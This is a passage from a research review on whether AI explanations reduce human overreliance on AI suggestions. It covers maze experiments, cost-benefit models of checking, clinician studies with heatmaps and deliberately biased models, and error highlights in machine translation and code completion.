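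The third experiment changed the highlight to make mistakes in the hard mazes easier to see. For 16 new participants, the highlight stopped where the path hit a wall, but this was not clearly better than the ordinary highlight. For another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is small, and a real system could hardly offer such a display, because a program that could detect the wall would search for another route. Still, the result suggests that people reject an answer once they can plainly see it is wrong.

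In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved half of their hard mazes for $0.01 per correct answer and half for $0.50. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, and its estimated effect was more than twice that of the higher pay.

The fifth experiment measured how much 76 people valued an explanation. They chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's answer, and a maze that paid less but also came with an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits, then fell to 25 if the person accepted it or rose to 75 if they refused. After five choices, the offer was close to the point where the person had no preference, and the difference between that offer and 100 credits was the explanation's value to them. People valued highlighted paths 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 credits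 more than written directions. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

The cost-benefit account could explain why explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Judging a beer review takes little more effort than checking the highlights, and following an argument about a law-school question takes about as much work as answering the question. Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that few existing methods make checking substantially easier than doing the task, so researchers may need to build new ones.

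However, the maze explanations were unusually good. Unlike LIME or SHAP scores, they let a careful user catch every error, because the path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and was sound otherwise.

### When checking pays

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking catches 80% of its errors, and a right answer earns $0.30. If the user corrects every error they catch, checking earns them an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × $0.30 = $0.048 more per case. At $12 an hour, 10 seconds of checking costs $0.033 and 30 seconds costs $0.10, so checking is worthwhile if it takes 10 seconds but not if it takes 30.

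| Way of checking | Errors caught | Gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, 30 seconds | 80% | $0.048 | $0.100 | −$0.052 |
| Explanation that exposes errors, 10 seconds | 80% | $0.048 | $0.033 | +$0.015 |
| Highlight that exposes few errors, 10 seconds | 20% | $0.012 | $0.033 | −$0.021 |

An explanation that cuts checking time to 10 seconds makes checking worthwhile only if it still reveals most of the errors. The highlight in the last row saves as much time, but a user would earn more by ignoring it unless they can check it in under 3.6 seconds. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, even a check that caught 80% of its errors would gain just $0.012.

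Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. A person who wants to maximise their payoff accepts if:

**AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)**

With a reward of $0.30, no penalty and $0.10 worth of effort, the last term is 0.33. Even a user who is always right when working alone would then do better to accept the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time. Overreliance can therefore be rational for the user, though it is not in the interest of a patient or customer harmed by the mistake.

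Holstein and colleagues tested whether different pay would change how people rely on AI. They had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI whose confidence they could see. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. Another earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had solved the case themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had solved the case themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The bonus limited to low-confidence cases reduced overreliance and improved the combined results of person and AI. The bonus available on every case led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. Another approach is to use interfaces that force people to think before they accept a suggestion.

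### Hard to find or hard to decide

In the mazes, explanations helped most when the task was hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite in an experiment with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and decided which of five professions each person had. They all saw a logistic regression classifier's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights showing which words counted for and against it.

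The analysis covers 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. A score of 0 means everyone gave the same answer, and 1 means the answers were spread as evenly as random guesses. Scores ranged from 0.10 for the easiest biography, where 92% of people chose the same profession, to 0.66 for the hardest, where 47% did.

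People accepted more wrong predictions as difficulty rose, with or without highlights. Highlights reduced overreliance on the AI for the easiest biographies, but the benefit disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5. For the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions than people without them. This change in effect was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The apparent harm for the hardest biographies is especially uncertain because there were only 14 biographies in total.

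The two experiments involve different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to search, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn path makes that answer easy to check. A biography is hard when more than one profession seems to fit, though it takes no longer to read than an easy one, and highlighted words can't show which profession is right. Someone who knows the answer may notice that the AI relied on the wrong words, but someone who is unsure has nothing to compare the highlights with. Many difficult decisions in practice, such as a diagnosis from an unclear medical image, are more like the biographies.

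The benefit of highlights on easy biographies is still puzzling. The cost-benefit account predicts little effect when people can easily decide alone, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. They suggest that people could verify the AI's prediction because they knew the answer, but people without highlights knew it too. Perhaps the highlights made the AI's mistake harder to overlook.

### Explanations that people don't read

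In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered, largely by accident, how often people skip explanations. Participants used a table of data to predict, in two steps, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw a text, a bar chart or highlights in the table.

In the second round of the study, the researchers checked for careless participants by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% failed the test. This probably exaggerates how often people ignore explanations, because the instruction appeared with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and the researchers later decided that they had hidden it too well. But decision times also suggest that many people barely looked at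 the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

People took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible use of effort. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in 16% of the cases where they agreed and 41% of those where they disagreed, so checking would be much more useful after a disagreement. However, people are least likely to look for the mistakes they share with the AI.

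People took longer when they saw an explanation, but they did not necessarily check the AI's answer better. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with a text explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds that they switched to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none. But among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). The text explanations and bar charts came in the second round, which used a different AI model, so the differences between formats may partly reflect the change of model.

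People may pay more attention to an explanation if it gives them something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, separates cues that make checking easier from cues that only make an answer look authoritative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence for a language model's fact-checks one click away. People used it in every condition, though less often when they also saw a written explanation.

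### Higher stakes

If people weigh effort against reward, they should check more carefully when more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), people took more time when the stakes were higher but did not make better decisions. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of up to £1.50. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and expected up to £4.50.

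When working with the AI, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, but it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses and was no more accurate. Its median relative self-reliance (RSR) was 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the low-stakes group (p = 0.054). People in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer, but the fitted model shows almost no such link in the high-stakes group.

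This seems to contradict the maze experiment, where higher pay reduced overreliance, but the tasks were different. More effort can always solve a maze, while looking longer at an ambiguous picture may not resolve it. Participants in the diagnosis experiment also saw no explanation that could have helped them check. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to validate their own judgement and deferred to the AI under pressure. The pay differed too, since the maze bonus depended on each answer and the diagnosis bonus on overall accuracy. Because the diagnosis experiment had so few participants, it is stronger evidence that high stakes don't guarantee careful checking than that they make checking less careful.

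Stakes can also affect whether people ask for advice at all. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. Access to the advice made them less accurate whether or not money was at stake.

### Long runs of trials

Many of these experiments ask people to judge dozens of cases in a row, such as the 50 reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, also from the Munich group, tested whether this makes participants careless. Forty-seven people classified 50 biographies, with one wrong AI prediction in every block of five. Among those who did all 50 in one session, the fitted rate of overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while their time per biography fell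 from about 24 seconds to 10.

Other participants did the ten blocks as separate sessions, at least an hour apart. If fatigue were the cause, they should have accepted fewer wrong predictions, but on average they accepted more. Within this group, overreliance rose over time among people who saw highlights and fell slightly among those who did not, although the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Splitting up the work may not have reduced fatigue, since participants complained about the number of sessions.

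The researchers did not determine whether people tire of checking or come to trust the AI more. Either way, an average over 50 biographies combines careful early decisions with hastier later ones. It may therefore overstate how often occasional users accept wrong suggestions and understate how often people who review suggestions all day do so.

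## Heatmaps and feature lists in medical decisions

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers with no training in the task. A doctor knows which parts of a scan matter, so might notice when a heatmap shows that a model relied on the wrong ones. But a specialist may have little need for a display that shows where to look.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies that asked clinicians to evaluate explanations of AI systems for medical images. In 37 of them (72.5%), the explanations were feature attributions, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps. Clinicians tended to rate explanations of all kinds favorably. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and clinicians found the explanations useful in 20 of 22. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations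 protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes, of which two found a benefit and two found harm. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias.

The review also lists 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnostic decisions, but this count overstates the benefit of explanations. In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues themselves note that the heatmap added no significant benefit and that 31% of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong.

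### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

That 31% is based on little evidence. In the original study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), participants, most of them still in training, judged whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. They graded each scan first alone, then after seeing the AI's grade, and finally after seeing a heatmap.

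The AI, a convolutional network, was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and picked SmoothGrad, which matched the network's behaviour best, so an unfaithful heatmap is unlikely to explain the weak result.

| Who was right | Doctor alone | After the AI's grade | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Only the AI | 94 | 58 | 54 |
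| Only the doctor | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Neither | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the AI's grade, the neurosurgeons changed 44 answers, 36 for the better and 8 for the worse. They accepted 36 of the 94 corrections the AI offered (a RAIR of 38%) and kept 42 of the 50 correct answers it contradicted (an RSR of 84%). In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people without highlights had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The neurosurgeons may have judged the advice somewhat better, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Their main problem was underreliance, since they turned down 58 of the 94 corrections.

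The heatmap changed only 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. The 31% in the review is four of those 13 changes, which is too few to show how often heatmaps mislead doctors. More importantly, the doctors were still wrong in 105 cases after seeing the AI's grade, and the heatmap led them to correct only nine. They had already answered twice by then, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds again.

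Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. On average, the doctors rated the heatmaps' match with their own judgement at 6.1 out of 10. A close match did not guarantee a correct prediction. The heatmap for one correct prediction scored 3.1, while the heatmap for a wrong one scored 6.7, though the researchers have doubts about the official diagnosis for that scan.

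The doctors could choose whether to see the heatmap for each scan, and 23 of the 35 chose to see it for fewer than 30% of the scans. Five never did. They were more likely to say yes when the AI disagreed with them. But in 39 of the 89 cases where the AI was wrong, the doctor had made the same mistake alone, so there was no disagreement to prompt a check.

### Deliberately biased models

The neurosurgeons' AI made few mistakes, so that study provided little evidence on whether heatmaps reveal an AI's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed short descriptions, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or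 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

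| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore have helped a little, but they clearly did not bring performance back to about 73%, which clinicians could have achieved by ignoring the biased predictions.

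In Fok and Weld's example, the doctor sees a highlight outside the lung and notices the faulty reasoning, but the clinicians in this study apparently didn't notice such faults. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who doesn't know that a model can infer age from bones might mistake a coloured rib for imprecise highlighting of the lung behind it.

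Heatmaps also did not reduce radiologists' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without numerical details, in a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their main analysis because the researchers had made the explanations by hand. They also describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

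### Advice that is always correct

The most encouraging result for annotated images comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion came with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was. They also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or an experienced radiologist.

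Physicians were most accurate when they saw annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI. Annotations raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% (p = 0.042), to the level of the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

However, every suggestion in the study was correct, so a physician who accepted all of them without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. RSR can't be calculated because there was no wrong advice to resist. Anything that made the suggestions more persuasive would also have raised accuracy. The study therefore shows that annotations can reduce underreliance, which is useful given how many good corrections the neurosurgeons rejected. It can't show whether the same annotations would lead physicians to accept a wrong diagnosis.

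*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. The researchers used only correct advice to keep the study short, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could have made participants perform worse.

### Feature lists and drug doses

Treatment decisions often have no agreed right answer. In intensive care, doctors treating sepsis disagree widely about how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose both doses for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the features that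 had most influenced the recommendation.

The researchers measured how far the average dose moved from what doctors prescribed without advice. The AI's recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by 90 ml per hour, and the recommendation with a feature list moved it by 85. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the list. Doctors took about as long per patient with the list (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they probably didn't study the list closely.

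One possible reason, according to Nagendran and colleagues, is that the recommendation alone had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion. Another is that the list was too basic. Some doctors also said that the listed features made no physiological sense. This is a problem for any medical explanation, because an AI may be useful precisely when it detects patterns that doctors don't recognise, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern could look wrong to them.

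The study measured how much doctors' decisions changed, so it can't show whether any of the changes would have been good for patients. It does cast doubt on using ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, because doctors who said they found the explanations useful followed the explained recommendations no more closely than doctors who didn't. Ratings can make the same kind of tool look better. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites another study of sepsis treatment, in which clinicians rated an AI as more useful when it came with feature explanations.

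### Specialists and non-specialists

Non-specialists seem to gain more from explanations, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the X-ray study, the improvement was statistically significant for non-radiologists but not for radiologists, yet the two estimates differed by only about two percentage points. The radiologists also performed better to begin with, so they had less room to improve. On the one especially difficult X-ray, annotations seemed to help them considerably too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians also benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

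Specialist knowledge matters more when the advice is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues describe a study of a skin problem in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI's incorrect advice. They also cite a radiology study in which bad advice affected specialists too, but specialists rejected it considerably more often than non-specialists did.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues that included explanations written by a language model. Lay people who saw explanations became more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

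Explanations are therefore likely to be most persuasive to the readers who are least able to check them. A general practitioner has more reason than a dermatologist to want help with a skin lesion, but is less likely to notice when the explanation is wrong. Experience within a specialty may matter less than having the right specialty. Among the intensive care doctors, years of practice had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI.

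### What clinicians ask for

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box around the relevant area combined with a written report, and rated this format above the others for clarity, completeness, speed and practical use. Yet 50% of the participants trusted the false AI diagnoses they were shown.

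Preferences also depend on which formats a study compares. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, as summarized in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), 63 surgeons and physicians deciding on blood products before an operation preferred explanations in clinical language to raw SHAP charts. They also accepted the AI's advice more readily with the clinical version, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on how often the advice was right.

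*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanation formats on 39 nurses and physicians. The AI was a network that predicts which hospital patients will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw feature scores, counterfactuals showing which changes would lower the predicted risk, and if-then rules. Feature scores did best on trust, understanding and how much they changed participants' views of which signs mattered. Nearly half of the participants wanted several formats together. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the study did not test whether any format would expose a false alarm.

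More detailed explanations can make decisions worse. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a breast-cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour. The clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, and found them harder to understand. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

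The gap between ratings and decisions also appears within single studies. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which had only 10 clinicians, participants chose SHAP in 58% of cases, but went along with the AI 86% of the time in an experiment that included deliberate misclassifications. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinical geneticists diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heatmaps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but the support had little effect on their overall performance.

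Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and clinical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. Three small studies of prostate scans support their conclusion about concepts. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and similar attributions poorly because they marked the wrong places. In a companion study, such displays did not help radiologists find more lesions. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts scored the scans more accurately.

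The evidence for examples is less certain. The review's strongest study of them, by Mertes and colleagues, tested 118 people who were not medical experts, and the advantages it found were in ratings such as trust and satisfaction. Federico Cabitza and colleagues did measure diagnostic accuracy, which rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 clinicians saw similar cases. But in a 2024 X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, which *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises, physicians were more accurate with explanations that marked features of the image than with comparisons to typical examples.

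Another option is to explain why a prediction is uncertain. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested this with five medical experts who classified blood cells. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses when shown an uncertainty score. Explaining the uncertainty made them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The researchers did not report the same improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which clinicians are least likely to question.

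Reviews of the wider literature give different impressions depending on what they count. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy, while 22 showed that the format matters, with some formats adding mental effort or causing overreliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts more narrowly, covering 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The same review includes two studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained incorrect advice, so explanations sometimes help clinicians notice errors.

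### Explanations in clinical use

Few researchers have tested explanations in the care of real patients. Ud Din and colleagues list 51 studies, and only four did so. In the earliest, from 2020, Carlile and colleagues added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to an emergency department's routine reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

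Two studies from 2025 had more positive results. Liu and colleagues tested a system that explains its grading of narrowed neck arteries during ultrasound scans, and diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. Bashir and colleagues tested explanations of fetal growth scans with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. The system outlined the anatomical structures it had used, and the clinicians judged the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases.

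Both 2025 systems worked with ultrasound, where an operator can move the probe to get a better image. An outline around the wrong structure could prompt the operator to do so, which may make explanations more useful in ultrasound than on a finished X-ray. However, the fetal study's figure is a rating, and an improvement with a complete system doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better, or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI.

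## Marking doubtful words in translations and code

Error-span highlights mark doubtful words in a model's answer, unlike heatmaps on scans, which mark what the model used to reach its answer. Translators and programmers usually keep most of a machine's draft and repair the rest, so a display that showed where the faults were could save them a lot of searching.

Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professional translators in the QE4PE study. Twenty-four did the main editing, 12 from English into Italian and 12 into Dutch. They all corrected the open model NLLB's translations of the same 64 documents, about 8,700 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Six others had edited the translations beforehand to provide the human-made highlights, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

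In each language, three translators worked with each of four displays:

- **None:** the plain translation.
- **Human:** words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.
- **XCOMET:** errors predicted by the quality-estimation model XCOMET-XXL.
- **Variation:** words whose probability varied most between repeated runs of NLLB.

A warm-up task ranked the translators by speed, and each group of three got one fast, one average and one slow translator.

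### Speed, edits and remaining errors

No display made translators consistently faster. Those who were fast in the warm-up stayed fast, whatever highlights they saw. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the translator and the passage, but only 41% without them. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights sped up the Italian group. However, their model has positive coefficients for highlighted Italian text, which would normally mean longer editing times, so it is unclear whether highlights sped this group up or slowed it down.

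The type of text mattered more. At the end, every translator edited a few related documents without highlights as a personal baseline. Compared with that baseline, two-thirds of the translators who had seen highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, while the marks in social media posts are often on clumsy phrases that take seconds to fix.

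The table shows how much text each group edited. The last column gives the number of errors that remained in a sample of 148 passages, averaged over the three translators. Before editing, the sample had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

| Display | Text marked | Text edited | Marked text edited | Unmarked text edited | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, none | – | 5% | – | – | 98 |
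| Italian, human | 15% | 12% | 37% | 8% | 44 |
| Italian, XCOMET | 12% | 16% | 28% | 14% | 99 |
| Italian, variation | 16% | 13% | 25% | 11% | 119 |
| Dutch, none | – | 14% | – | – | 101 |
| Dutch, human | 20% | 10% | 26% | 6% | 120 |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 12% | 9% | 24% | 7% | 134 |
| Dutch, variation | 20% | 11% | 20% | 8% | 84 |

The percentages are based on characters, which makes the highlights look less accurate than they were. If a translator changes the Italian "traduttore" (a male translator) to "traduttrice" (a female one), only the ending counts as edited, although highlighting the word was correct.

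Translators were two to five times as likely to edit marked text as unmarked text. But about half of the text they edited was unmarked when they had human highlights, and roughly two-thirds or more was unmarked when they had automatic ones.

Italian translators edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. To find out whether the highlights caused edits, Sarti and colleagues checked how often translators without highlights edited the same words. In Italian, translators edited 37% of the text in human highlights when they could see the highlights and 18% when they couldn't. The automatic highlights also roughly doubled the rate. In Dutch, the highlights made almost no difference (26% and 28% for the human highlights).

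Sarti and colleagues suspect that cultural differences affect how readily translators act on highlights. But with three people per group, one unusual translator can produce such a pattern. One Dutch translator without highlights edited 32% of the social media text, while the other two edited 7% and 18%. Without that person, the Dutch baseline would fall to about 9%, close to the rates in the groups with highlights.

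### Why human highlights were little better

The human highlights matched translators' edits best, but they didn't make anyone reliably faster, and translators did not rate them as more useful than the automatic ones.

Human highlights had little advantage over automatic ones on planted errors. Sarti and colleagues inserted 13 serious errors into the translations, such as a missing negation or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44% of these without highlights, 63% with human highlights and 60% with either automatic kind. The variation highlights, one of the automatic kinds, marked all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators who saw them left 40% uncorrected. The marks did not show what was wrong, and four of the six translators who saw one where the negation was missing did not restore it.

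The exception is the number of errors left in Italian, which was less than half as high with human highlights as with any other display. In Dutch, more errors remained with human highlights than with none. Editing greatly improved overall quality ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, in every group, and the ratings differed little between displays.

Most translators said the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors, which is hard to reconcile with the results for planted errors. One described them as "more of an eye distraction". Others said the highlights had missed errors, so they ignored them and checked every sentence. This may explain why better highlights saved so little time. Highlights reduce checking time only if the editor can safely skip the rest of the text, which a professional responsible for the whole translation can't do.

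### Improbable code and wrong code

In their code-completion study, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight. Thirty programmers at a US technology company each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, with ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69, and one had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The researchers set these thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

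| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Unmarked tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers were clearly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003), but the advantage over no highlights was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the difference. Programmers also added less code of their own with edit-based highlights than with none. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

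Edit-based highlights also changed where people edited. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens these highlights marked, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was marked. When highlights marked improbable tokens instead, the figures were 26% and 23%, so programmers mostly ignored those marks.

In a program that converts numbers to base 7, the probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". The model had several good options at the start of a statement or in a new function name, so even a correct word could have a low probability. The edit-based display marked only a stray "0", which made the program fail its tests.

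A mistake can also have a high probability if it is common in the training data. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a popular library function that programmers know is unsuitable for certain uses. A model may assign that function a probability close to 1, so a display that marks only low-probability words would leave it unmarked.

HiLDe is a programming assistant that tries to highlight only the choices that matter. At each step, it takes the other tokens the model might have written and previews the code that would follow each one. A second language model then checks whether each alternative would change what the program does. The display marks a token only if at least one alternative would make a significant difference, such as storing passwords more securely, so it leaves a choice between two variable names unmarked.

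Eighteen programmers used HiLDe and an ordinary assistant on four tasks that tend to produce insecure code. Their code had significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe. The improvement can't be credited to the highlights alone, because programmers could also click on a highlight to see a list of alternatives with explanations. Translators in the QE4PE study were not shown alternatives.

Ordinary text has the same problem. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The date is wrong (it was 1903), but a token-level score also casts some doubt on "physicist" because other words could have followed "Polish". SpanUQ instead gives doubt scores to whole claims, with 0.81 for "1901" and 0.08 for "Polish physicist". It learns these scores from how often a claim lacks support when the model answers the same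 question repeatedly. This removes doubt about wording, but a false date that the model repeats every time would still get a low doubt score.

### How much to mark

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the programmers other designs. Almost all the programmers rejected exact percentages on individual tokens, because the numbers meant little without context and they had no attention to spare for interpreting them. Most also disliked a single score for the whole program, because they would still have to find the fault themselves. They responded better to several shades of one colour, which could help them decide which parts of a long program to check first.

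Programmers also objected to too many marks. One recalled seeing probability highlights on every second or third line and ignoring them all. In early trials of HiLDe, Anaya González and colleagues found that heavy highlighting overwhelmed users, so they adjusted HiLDe to mark only a few places.

People reading prose may want more of the text coloured than programmers do. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), users preferred a display that coloured every phrase of an answer according to how factual it was. The researchers had made up both the answer and the scores, so these users never had to deal with incorrect scores. They were also only judging an answer, whereas the programmers had to keep working in the coloured text. Colouring every phrase does let readers distinguish a phrase that scored well from one that wasn't scored.

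### Needless edits and missed errors

A display can mark a correct word, which the editor may then change unnecessarily. It can also leave a wrong word unmarked, and the editor may assume the word is correct because it has no mark.

In an invented example, a translation of 1,000 words contains 50 errors. The display marks 100 words as doubtful, 35 of which are wrong. Without the marks, an editor would find 60% of the errors, or 30. With them, the editor finds 80% of the marked errors, or 28, and the total depends on how carefully they read the unmarked words, which contain the other 15 errors.

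| Share of unmarked errors found | Errors found in total | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as without highlights | 28 + 9 = 37 | 13 |
| 20% | 28 + 3 = 31 | 19 |
| None | 28 + 0 = 28 | 22 |

An editor who reads only the marked words misses more errors than one who has no highlights. In general, a display reduces the number of missed errors only if:

**r × (m − a) > (1 − r) × (a − u)**

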